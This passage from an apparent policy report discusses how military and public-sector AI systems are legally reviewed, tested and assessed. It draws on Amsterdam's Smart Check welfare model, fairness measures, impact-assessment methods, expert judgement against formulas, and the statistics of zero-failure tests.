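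The second difficulty is that reviewers traditionally examine a finished weapon, whereas suppliers keep updating and retraining AI. Wood and Hamilton point out that testing one version can take longer than building the next. Someone also has to decide when an updated system counts as "new".

The third difficulty is reliability. A reviewer has to foresee the effects of a system in normal use, but AI can perform worse when conditions differ from its training data. An enemy may also have tampered with that data in a way that ordinary tests do not reveal.

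The fourth problem is that companies hold much of the information reviewers need. The state has the duty to review, but the supplier may have most of the test data and the people who understand it. Trade secrets, fear of liability and military classification discourage sharing, and few reviewers have the expertise to know what to ask for.

Wood and Hamilton propose placing military lawyers and operational advisers inside defence companies so that the companies can consult them during development. The advisers would hear about problems while they were still easy to fix. But the companies would decide when to ask, so a state would still need a contractual right to the test data. Someone who did not advise on the design should carry out the final review.

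Goussac and Liivoja stress that reviewers apply existing law and so cannot decide whether states should ban particular uses of military AI.

### Reviewing again after deployment

Most rules on repeating a review apply when the system or its use changes. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if changes to the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take a weapon substantially outside what officials approved. Buchan similarly reads Article 36 as requiring a new review after a material change. On this reading, modifying software that defends a network so that it can attack the enemy's network requires a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel does not.

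Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, uses an imaginary case to show what rules on repeating legal reviews can miss. Officers under pressure use a chatbot to analyse targets and word their questions urgently, and the chatbot responds by favouring speed over accuracy. After a month, an outside organisation reports that many of the approved targets were civilians. Most rules on repeating reviews would not have applied, because the chatbot had this tendency all along and only people's knowledge of it had changed.

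Kwik would treat every approval as provisional. The state would keep collecting data after deployment and revise its legal assessment when it learned something important. The ICRC recommends new tests when a system performs worse in combat than expected, but an updated legal review only when the system or its use changes. In Kwik's case, engineers would retest the chatbot, but the recommendations would not expressly require lawyers to reconsider their approval.

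Buchan rejects the idea that states must review AI continuously. Kwik recommends continuous review as good practice but concedes that current law probably does not require it, so the two disagree less than it seems. Continuous review would be expensive, and probably too slow to have prevented most of the harm in that month.

Kwik therefore adds monitoring by the units that use the system. A unit that sees one mistake may dismiss it as an accident, but if six units share their reports, someone may notice a pattern. Such monitoring depends on information that armed forces often fail to collect. Kwik cites research finding that American assessments after attacks were short of resources and mostly concerned whether the attack had achieved its military aim.

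### American and British guidance

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises government test teams. It accepts that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components, because their outputs are unpredictable and small changes in input can have large effects. Testers therefore cannot easily generalise from the cases they tried. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and checking that they could test each requirement in practice. It also recommends supplementing physical tests with mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour, and testing how far operators trust the system.

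Britain's main document is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a ministry-wide directive that covers much more than testing. According to a summary in the policy database AGORA, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, the ministry's AI must comply with national and international law and follow principles that include human responsibility and reliability. The law firm Burges Salmon expects legal compliance to be part of the ministry's general process for assuring AI, whereas in the United States legal review and testing are separate. The British approach may bring lawyers and testers together earlier, but it could also reduce legal review to one item on a long checklist.

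Neither document seems to have a successor yet. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, June 2025) invited people to help with a second version of the American guidebook. The Department of Defense published a companion volume, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, in September 2025. DAU's official *Policies and Guides Change Log*, with entries up to April 2026, lists no second version, but this is weak evidence because it omits the September volume too. In Britain, *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, June 2026) was still examining the practical difficulties of applying the first part of JSP 936. Burges Salmon describes newer guidance for suppliers, with templates and checklists, but the legal content of that guidance was unfinished when the firm wrote.

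### A tool that suggests targets

Suppose an army is considering a tool that, like the one in Kwik's case, reads intelligence reports and suggests which buildings the enemy is using. Staff officers check each suggestion, and a commander decides whether to attack.

The supplier tested the tool on 1,000 buildings, half of them military. The tool flagged 475 of the military buildings (95 per cent) and 25 of the civilian ones (5 per cent), so 95 per cent of the buildings it flagged were military.

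The army wants to use it in a town where only 20 of 1,000 buildings are military. With the same error rates, the tool would flag 19 of those 20, along with 49 of the 980 civilian buildings:

share of suggestions that are right = 19 ÷ (19 + 49) ≈ 28%

Nearly three quarters of the suggestions would be civilian buildings, even though the tool would work as well as it did in the test. A lawyer who saw only the 95 per cent figure would badly misjudge the risk. The table shows how the rest of the work is divided.

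| Subject | What engineers can measure | What the lawyer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | The share of wrong suggestions in places like this town | Whether any use is lawful at that rate, and with what precautions |
| Pressure | Whether urgent wording changes the answers to the same 500 questions | Whether training is enough, or the army must withhold the tool |
| Staff | How many planted mistakes officers catch in the time they will have | Whether the officers are judging the suggestions or just approving them |
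| Old information | The age of the reports behind each suggestion | How officers must confirm that the enemy still uses the building |
| Scope | Which regions and types of building the tests covered | Which uses to allow |

The lawyer might approve the tool for buildings in regions like those in the tests, if officers use a separate source to confirm every suggestion. The commander would still have to judge proportionality before each attack, because the lawyer cannot do that months in advance. The conditions also have to be realistic. If officers receive 68 suggestions an hour and need 20 minutes to confirm each one, they will probably start skipping the check, so the approval should limit the number of suggestions.

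The army should reopen the review if an update changes which buildings the tool suggests, or if staff want to use it in another region or to identify people. It should do the same if the enemy learns to deceive the tool, or if the state's legal obligations change. Even an update that only makes the tool run faster on the same hardware matters if officers then have less time for each suggestion. A new screen layout that hides the age of the reports could also make suggestions harder for officers to judge. Engineers can check for this by repeating the test with planted mistakes.

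Reports of attacks on civilian buildings should also reopen the review, even if nobody has altered the tool. Lawyers may need weeks to reach a new decision, so the approval should name an officer who can suspend the tool at once. That officer should receive the reports directly from the units that use the tool.

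## Deciding whether a use is appropriate

After a lawyer confirms that an organisation may legally use a system, someone still has to decide whether it should. That depends on what happens to people when the system is wrong, how they regard the institution using it, and whether something simpler would solve the problem. Reviewers have several methods for examining these questions, but they disagree about whether experts are entitled to settle them.

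### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers were already reading every application and passing suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped the model would send fewer people to investigators and find more of the real errors. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

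The case is unusually well documented because the city gave several versions of the model to journalists from MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the investigative organisation Lighthouse Reports. Their joint article is available from the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and returned the totals.

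Amsterdam had good reason to be careful after the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Smart Check's designers therefore chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace to particular factors. They included 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations.

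### Four measures of the same bias

A model that leaves out nationality can still treat nationalities differently, because other factors can be related to nationality, so the city tested for bias. The table gives figures for the first model, taken from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and restated per 1,000 applicants.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
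|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33% | 40% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 44% | 26% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but harder on Dutch applicants by the share of flags that were wrong. The measures can conflict because city staff had judged that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigation, against 47 per cent of the Dutch. These judgements may have been biased, and the city admitted that they were partly subjective.

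Officials decided to equalise the number of wrongly flagged people per 1,000 applicants. They reasoned that a needless investigation was the main harm, so every group should bear the same amount of it. This sounds fair, but it does not give innocent applicants an equal chance of being left alone. Suppose the model had wrongly flagged exactly 150 per 1,000 in both groups. About 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, so the risks for these people would have been:

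non-Dutch: 150 ÷ 403 ≈ 37%

Dutch: 150 ÷ 530 ≈ 28%

If the two groups need investigation at different rates, a model that wrongly flags anyone cannot equalise both measures. Choosing between the measures means deciding who should bear the mistakes, and more data would not settle that.

### The correction and the pilot

The city ran the first model on about a year of recent applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they automate a task. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

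To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, they gave non-Western applicants less weight and Western applicants more. Among people who had not needed it, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between a foreign background and a faulty application. The gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

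The correction had disadvantages that the city's chosen measure did not reflect. Lighthouse Reports found that the share of flags that were wrong differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants than before, and that full-time parents were at a greater disadvantage. The city had not tested for bias against parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned officials about this kind of problem. A model that is fair to migrants on average may still be unfair to migrant women, and testers cannot check every combination of characteristics.

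In mid-2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It sent more people to investigators instead of fewer, and the share who turned out to need investigating barely rose.

The model probably flagged too many people because its training data led it to greatly overestimate how many applications were faulty. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed the excess of flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

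Some of that reversal could be due to chance, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. It would then have wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, the figures would be 195 women and 160 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in thirty.

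### The objections of the Participation Council

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 people including welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer factors and to drop age. But after two more meetings the members remained opposed, and in March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. They called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

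The 3 per cent figure is not decisive, because Smart Check looked for serious errors of any kind, not only fraud, and caseworkers were already screening everyone. The members also had other reasons. Advocates feared that an algorithm's mistakes would be harder to correct, because officials could hide behind it. They also thought the city was working on the wrong problem, because recipients were struggling with rising prices and with rules that made them document every change in their lives. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

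Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought there was "too much emotion in that group" for it ever to approve. He may have been right about the outcome, but the members' distrust came partly from long experience of the welfare office, and a model that decides whom to investigate depends on people being willing to deal honestly with that office. If people expect to be treated as suspects, some will not apply, including some who are entitled to help, and a test on submitted applications cannot detect this.

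### What the tests showed and what the city decided

The pilot gave the city evidence that the model did not work as promised, but it did not show that the model was less fair than the caseworkers or that its problems were permanent. The model replaced the caseworkers' first check during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. The caseworkers' earlier errors had also disproportionately affected women and Dutch nationals. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to work on the model's problems.

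In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. This was a political judgement about what he could defend in public. Another alderman could have accepted all the report's figures and still granted the extra year.

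The project had involved value judgements from the start. Some looked technical, such as the analysts' choice to correct for nationality but not for gender or parenthood. The city also had to decide whether people's past circumstances were a legitimate basis for suspecting them, and whether the money could be better spent elsewhere. It estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired people to contact residents personally instead.

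Stopping also had a drawback, because applicants went back to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that the city was proposing a change and had promised an improvement, so it had no reason to switch to a model that did no better. That justifies abandoning the model, but the caseworkers' bias still needs attention. The city promised a report on their biases but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

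The public record is also misleading. The city's Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025 and marks Smart Check as out of use. It still lists more equal treatment and better selection among the advantages of the new approach, and does not mention what happened in the pilot.

### The Council of Europe's method

According to the same entry, Amsterdam had completed a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment. Since the city had followed the usual procedures, a reviewer should ask what such assessments can influence.

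The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has developed one of the more thorough methods. Its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) covers risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has four elements: a context-based risk analysis, engagement with stakeholders, a full assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce harm and give people a remedy.

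The risk analysis normally comes first and has four steps:

1. The team outlines the system's purpose, its setting, its data and the people it may affect. The team should include both technical and non-technical experts.
2. It looks for conditions that make harm more likely, in the field where the system will be used, in how developers built it, and in how the organisation will run it. A history of discrimination in the field is one such condition.
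3. It lists the possible effects on particular rights and estimates how serious and how probable each one is.
4. It decides how much further work the risks justify, so that a low-risk system does not need the same scrutiny as Smart Check.

The method divides seriousness into scale (how bad the harm is), scope (how many people it affects, who they are and for how long) and reversibility. For Smart Check, the scale of a needless investigation ranges from a request for a bank statement to a home visit. Scope includes who is affected, and here everyone is applying because they are short of money. The city can pay a delayed benefit later, but this does not undo an eviction in the meantime. Counting wrongful flags does not capture these differences between cases.

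The analysis also helps a team decide early whether AI is an appropriate solution at all. This may be its most useful feature, because a team that has already spent two years on a model is likely to respond to objections to the whole idea by offering to change some variables rather than reconsider using AI.

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), the Alan Turing Institute's original proposal, is more specific about engaging stakeholders and sets out five steps. The team identifies who has a stake, considers how its own members' backgrounds may limit what they notice, and sets an objective for the engagement. It then chooses a method, such as interviews or a citizens' panel, and goes back to the affected people as the project develops and reports to them.

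HUDERIA is voluntary guidance, and organisations may adopt only the parts they want. An agency could complete the risk analysis, skip stakeholder engagement, and still say it used HUDERIA. When a report mentions HUDERIA, a reviewer should check which of the four elements the organisation carried out and when.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

Article 27 of the EU AI Act makes a shorter assessment compulsory. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk system. Banks and insurers must do so for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance.

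The organisation has to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups it may affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain what it will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain, and how people will oversee the system. The organisation then notifies the national regulator of the results.

The obligation was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed the duties for this class of high-risk systems, including those used in welfare and recruitment, to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Until then, organisations will carry out such assessments only voluntarily or because another law requires them.

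Article 27 should make it harder to put a system like Smart Check into use without considering complaints and errors. But the organisation that wants the system writes the assessment, and it only has to notify the regulator, not get approval. The Act's preamble encourages the organisation to involve affected groups and independent experts, but Article 27 doesn't require this. Amsterdam would probably have met the requirements easily, since it did more than Article 27 requires, but it still had a serious dispute about whether to proceed.

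### Z-Inspection and the emergency calls

In Z-Inspection, a procedure developed by Roberto Zicari and colleagues, an independent panel from several professions considers whether a use of an AI system is appropriate. The panel first checks for conflicts of interest and agrees on the limits of its work. Its members then describe realistic situations in which people use the system, and look for problems from the point of view of their own professions. They express the problems as tensions between values, link them to the European Commission's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI, and finally make recommendations.

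In *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2021), Zicari and colleagues applied the procedure to software used by the emergency medical service in Copenhagen. The software monitors emergency calls and alerts the dispatcher if the caller seems to be describing a cardiac arrest. Recognising a cardiac arrest minutes sooner matters because the dispatcher can tell the caller how to start resuscitation before the ambulance arrives. The panel included philosophers, social scientists and policy makers as well as technical, legal and medical experts.

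On recorded calls, the software had recognised about 84 per cent of cardiac arrests and the dispatchers about 73 per cent. In a randomised trial, however, among calls in which the software suspected a cardiac arrest, dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.1 per cent of the real ones, compared with 90.5 per cent for those who did not. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

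A doctor on such a panel might ask why good software helped so little, and an engineer might answer that its alerts come without reasons. A dispatcher with a frightened caller on the line has only seconds to decide whether to trust an alert. Accuracy and explainability are in tension here, because a simpler model whose alerts could be explained might miss more cardiac arrests.

The panel was also concerned that the training data probably did not cover enough languages, accents and ways of speaking. Software that is the most accurate on average could therefore work badly for a minority of callers. Z-Inspection distinguishes three kinds of dilemma. In a true dilemma, any choice sacrifices something important. A dilemma in practice exists only because of present limits on technology or resources, and a false dilemma is one that a better option would remove. The problem with accents looks like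 a dilemma in practice, because the service could collect more recordings from those callers. Until it does, someone has to decide whether to run the software for everyone.

This sorting is useful because it keeps people from arguing about principles when they could fix the problem. It would have helped in Amsterdam, where a higher threshold might have removed the excess flags but could not have settled which measure of fairness to use. However, a panel of experts has no more right than the city's analysts to make that choice for the public. The method also takes a lot of experts' time, so an organisation could apply it to only a few of its systems.

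### How many assessments get done

Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to assess the impact of automated decisions. In November 2025 it published its first register of AI systems across the federal government. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and noted the "limited presence" of completed impact assessments. They do not give a count, but they cite a separate register, compiled at Western University in Ontario, which found that only 4 per cent of 303 automated tools had a publicly available government assessment.

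The 4 per cent is not a compliance rate, because Canada's directive applies to systems that help make administrative decisions and many government tools do something else. Das and colleagues count 86 per cent of the systems in the federal register as tools for government employees, and many of these search or summarise documents. Some departments may also have completed assessments without publishing them. To calculate a compliance rate, someone would have to determine which of the 303 tools needed an assessment.

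The figure is still discouraging for anyone outside government, because an unpublished assessment can't help someone who wants to challenge a decision. The register also has gaps. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in it, and Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a tool immigration officers use to process visa applications, under that name. They also found little in the entries about how staff learn to use the systems or question their output. A search tool for border officers draws on 28 banks of personal data, but its entry barely explains how officers review the matches.

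### Whether experts may decide

Some critics accuse projects like Smart Check of technocracy, meaning that experts make decisions that belong to the public. IJmker and her colleagues on the city council learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after years of work. By then, officials and analysts had chosen the measure of fairness. IJmker said that questions such as what counts as bias and what kind of profiling is justified are for politics or ethics, and "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

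One reply is that elected members could not examine 409 systems in detail, so they have to delegate. Another is that they answer to majorities, which may care little about welfare recipients or migrants. If a council voted to place more of the wrongful investigations on migrants, that would still be unacceptable, and an expert in human rights should be able to say so. Finally, it was the city's analysts who discovered that caseworkers were biased, although the issue had not decided any election.

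These are good reasons to let experts investigate, publish what they find and object when a use would violate people's rights, but weaker reasons to let them choose between two defensible measures of fairness. A statistician has no special knowledge of whether a city should protect innocent applicants equally or spread the burden equally between groups. Experts also disagree, so a city that wanted to defer to them would first have to choose which ones. According to the Pulitzer Center article, the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions, whereas Amnesty International thinks public bodies should not use AI for such decisions at all.

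Other Dutch cities keep experts in an advisory role. Groningen has an independent ethics committee, and its first opinion, *Hoe zet de gemeente gegevens van het Inlichtingenbureau in bij het handhaven* (2023), answered an alderman's question about using data to enforce welfare rules. Rotterdam's Algoritmeadviesraad (algorithm advisory council) consists of academic experts. Such bodies leave the decision to people whom voters can remove. But an academic council is unlikely to know what a home visit is like for the person being visited, so it can't replace a body like Amsterdam's Participation Council.

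Other critics object that consultation is often for show. The Participation Council told Amsterdam to stop, and the city continued for more than a year. In January 2024, two months after the pilot ended, the city council abolished the Participation Council. Gemeente Amsterdam (2024) gives as the reason an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. It also announces a replacement and says that organisations representing recipients will be consulted in the meantime. Nothing in the decision connects the abolition with Smart Check, but it left recipients without the body that had objected.

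The city's defenders can answer that the consultation changed the model, and that being consulted does not entitle anyone to a veto. Fifteen people also can't speak for some 35,000 welfare recipients, many of whom might have preferred fewer investigations, however that was achieved. A survey could have checked whether they did. But the defence works only if the objection could have made a difference. If officials have already decided to build the system, they should tell the people they consult that only the details are open to change.

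A reviewer can look for signs of a real consultation. Such a consultation starts before the organisation signs a contract or builds anything, and the options include not using AI. The organisation states beforehand which findings would make it stop. It answers objections in writing, and the people who make the final decision receive the objections in full, not a summary by the project team.

The school district could do this with the drop-out scores, which led to phone calls that frightened families whose community had lost children to the care system. Before buying the software, it could ask these parents whether they want such calls and who should make them. If most would welcome a call from the class teacher but not from an official, the district can easily change its plan. If they reject any call based on a score, the board may still go ahead, but it should vote in public and explain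 to the families why it overrode their objection.

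## Weighing expert opinion against test results and reaching a decision

When the school board votes on the chatbot for distressed pupils, it will have test scores, clinicians' ratings, a legal opinion and some parents' objections. Suppose the chatbot replied safely to every test message, but an experienced counsellor expects it to do harm. The board has to decide how much weight to give her opinion. Psychologists have studied a similar question since the 1950s, and their results are mostly unfavourable to experts.

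### When formulas beat experts

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, for outcomes such as academic performance or response to treatment. The experts were usually clinical psychologists, and the formulas combined a few facts about each case. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, report that the formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison, although they used only some of the information the experts had.

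In 2000, William Grove and colleagues analysed 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, that compared formulas with expert judgement. Formulas did better in 63 of them and experts in 8, and the other 65 found no real difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental-health practitioners, also found formulas somewhat more accurate.

Experts are less accurate than formulas partly because they are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from the results of a personality test. The researcher, Lewis Goldberg, built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a formula gives the same diagnosis every time for the same test results.

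Doctors seem to do better at diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that diagnostic formulas were rarely superior to doctors' judgement. A formula that missed fewer sick people generally also cleared fewer healthy ones. The review had few studies to draw on. Still, an illness often produces strong signs that a doctor can learn to recognise, whereas there are no such clear signs of whether a student will do well in three years' time.

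All these studies concern predictions about many similar cases whose outcomes researchers could check. The board is making one decision about one chatbot and has no formula for it, so the studies don't show that a test score should outweigh the counsellor's opinion. They do support using a count wherever the district has one. If the counsellor thinks the chatbot "usually" leaves out the crisis line's number, someone should count how often it does.

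### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday, and then the professor breaks a leg. The formula does not include broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data, but a broken leg is easy to verify and makes the trip very unlikely.

The counsellor may know something comparable, for example that the school's messaging service cuts off any message after 160 characters, whereas the supplier sent every test message whole. The chatbot would then often miss the end of what a pupil wrote, and an engineer could confirm this in five minutes. Her feeling that the chatbot is "too cold" may also be correct, but it is harder to check, and the clinicians have already rated the replies for warmth.

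People override formulas too often because almost every case has some unusual detail, which can easily seem like a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding the formula. Suppose a tool is right nine times out of ten and an expert reverses 100 of its verdicts. If she chose them at random, she would correct about 10 mistakes and make about 90 new ones. She reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the verdicts she reverses are wrong, which is over five times the tool's usual error rate.

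*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reports that few bail judges in a large American city did better than an algorithm whose recommendations they could overrule. The algorithm recommended whether to release each defendant before trial, and defendants were assigned to judges more or less at random. For each judge, the researchers compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with an estimate of what that share would have been if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants.

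Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, overruling it raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, and nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than they would have by overruling recommendations at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a violent offence on release.

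The two groups had similar years of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A pattern from one city is a weak guide to whether any particular judge can be trusted, so an organisation needs a record of each override, the reason for it and what happened afterwards. *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), already expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. If they also record the outcomes, they can find out whose overrides help.

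### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman, who spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgement, expected to disagree with Klein, who had long studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions were good. But they agreed that skilled intuition develops only where the environment is regular enough to provide reliable clues and people get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

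Nurses on a ward for newborn babies meet both conditions. Some could recognise a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts meet neither condition, and in a study by Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein consider an expert's confidence a poor guide to accuracy, because it often reflects how well the information fits together rather than how good it is.

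Experts also tend to be better at some tasks in their field than at others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and auditors who are good at checking accounts may be poor at spotting fraud. The counsellor has years of practice recognising distress in pupils, and has often found out within days whether she was right. Predicting how a chatbot will affect several thousand pupils over a year is a different skill, and she has probably never had the chance to practise it.

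People who review AI systems for a living are often no better placed. If they approve a system, its effects may take a year to appear, and the reviewers may never hear about them. If they reject it, they never find out whether it would have worked. The feedback they do get can also mislead them. A reviewer who distrusts the attendance tool's flags at one school may have the officer check that school more closely. The officer will then find more mistakes there, even if the tool is equally accurate everywhere.

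The district can create some of the missing feedback. Before launch, each reviewer could write down a probability for each of ten events that the district can check within a term, such as more than 20 parents complaining or a pupil receiving no reply for an hour. After several reviews, the district would know whose forecasts had been good.

### What a clean test shows

The supplier's best evidence is that it sent the chatbot 3,000 messages mentioning self-harm and got a safe reply to every one. The calculation for floods in the attendance registers also applies here. If the failure rate p were above about 0.1 per cent, the chance of no failures, (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, would be below 5 per cent, so testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent.

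Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a quick version of this calculation to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new operation:

upper limit = 3 ÷ number of cases without a failure

It works for more than about 30 cases. The table gives the exact number of clean trials needed for some common limits.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
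|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

People often confuse the two percentages involved here. *CORE-RL* (2026) describes a way to certify AI systems that learn by trial and error, and it treats the two separately. The confidence level (95 per cent here) concerns how far a limited sample could mislead the testers. The acceptable failure rate is how much risk an organisation will tolerate. A statistician can advise the board on confidence, but the board has to choose the acceptable rate. If pupils send 20,000 such messages a year, a rate just under 0.1 per cent could still mean almost 20 unsafe replies.

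The calculation also requires independent trials. If the supplier wrote 30 messages and produced a hundred versions of each by changing names and dates, the chatbot may treat all the versions of a message alike. The test would be worth little more than 30 trials, and the limit would be nearly 10 per cent. The supplier also cannot count messages that it used to find and fix faults, because it changed the chatbot to pass them.

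Even with independent trials, the limit applies only to the conditions in the test. Suppose all 3,000 test messages were in English, 3 per cent of pupils' messages are in Farsi, and the chatbot fails on half of those. Its overall failure rate would be at least 1.5 per cent, 15 times the limit from the test.

This is also the best way to decide how much a clean test should reassure someone who has doubts. Suppose the counsellor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the chatbot has a fault that affects one message in 500. If the test messages could have triggered the fault, the chance of 3,000 clean replies despite it is only about 0.25 per cent:

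updated probability = (0.20 × 0.0025) ÷ (0.20 × 0.0025 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 0.06%

An expert may think there is a 20 per cent chance that an AI system has a particular fault, and a test may then find no sign of it. If the test would almost certainly have revealed the fault, she should now think it very unlikely. But if the fault occurs only when the messaging service cuts off a message, a test with whole messages would have found nothing whether or not the fault existed, and she should still think there is a 20 per cent chance. The board should therefore ask her what could go wrong, and ask the testers whether they would have seen it, before weighing her opinion against the test.

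Upper limits can also mislead people who compare two systems. Suppose a new chatbot had no failures in 300 trials and the old one had 5 in 1,000. Both have an upper limit of about 1 per cent, but the old one seems safer if its observed rate of 0.5 per cent is compared with the new one's upper limit. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against mixing methods in this way. It adds that combining several upper limits makes the result more pessimistic than the 5 per cent level suggests.

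### Asking experts for numbers

The board cannot test in advance whether the chatbot will make pupils less willing to talk to a counsellor next year, but it can ask experts for estimates. Using a fixed procedure to collect and combine estimates from several experts, known as structured elicitation, usually works better than asking one.

In the Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, experts give estimates and reasons anonymously. They then see the group's answers and may revise their own, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity keeps them from following the most senior person. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were usually more accurate than both ordinary discussion groups and the averaged estimates of people who had not interacted. The comparisons mostly used questions with checkable answers.

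Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method with 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025, and reported the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause a catastrophe within five years. Assuming that organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the risks an average estimate of at least 10 per cent. The average for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, was 21.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 16.9 to 26.4).

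That interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, so it would be just as narrow if the experts all shared a mistake. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. A catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and experts may have had different outcomes in mind. Tetlock's results are another reason for caution about five-year forecasts. The figures are more useful for deciding which risks to examine first than as probabilities in a calculation.

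The IDEA protocol is a variant of Delphi with more discussion. Its name stands for the four steps, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes:

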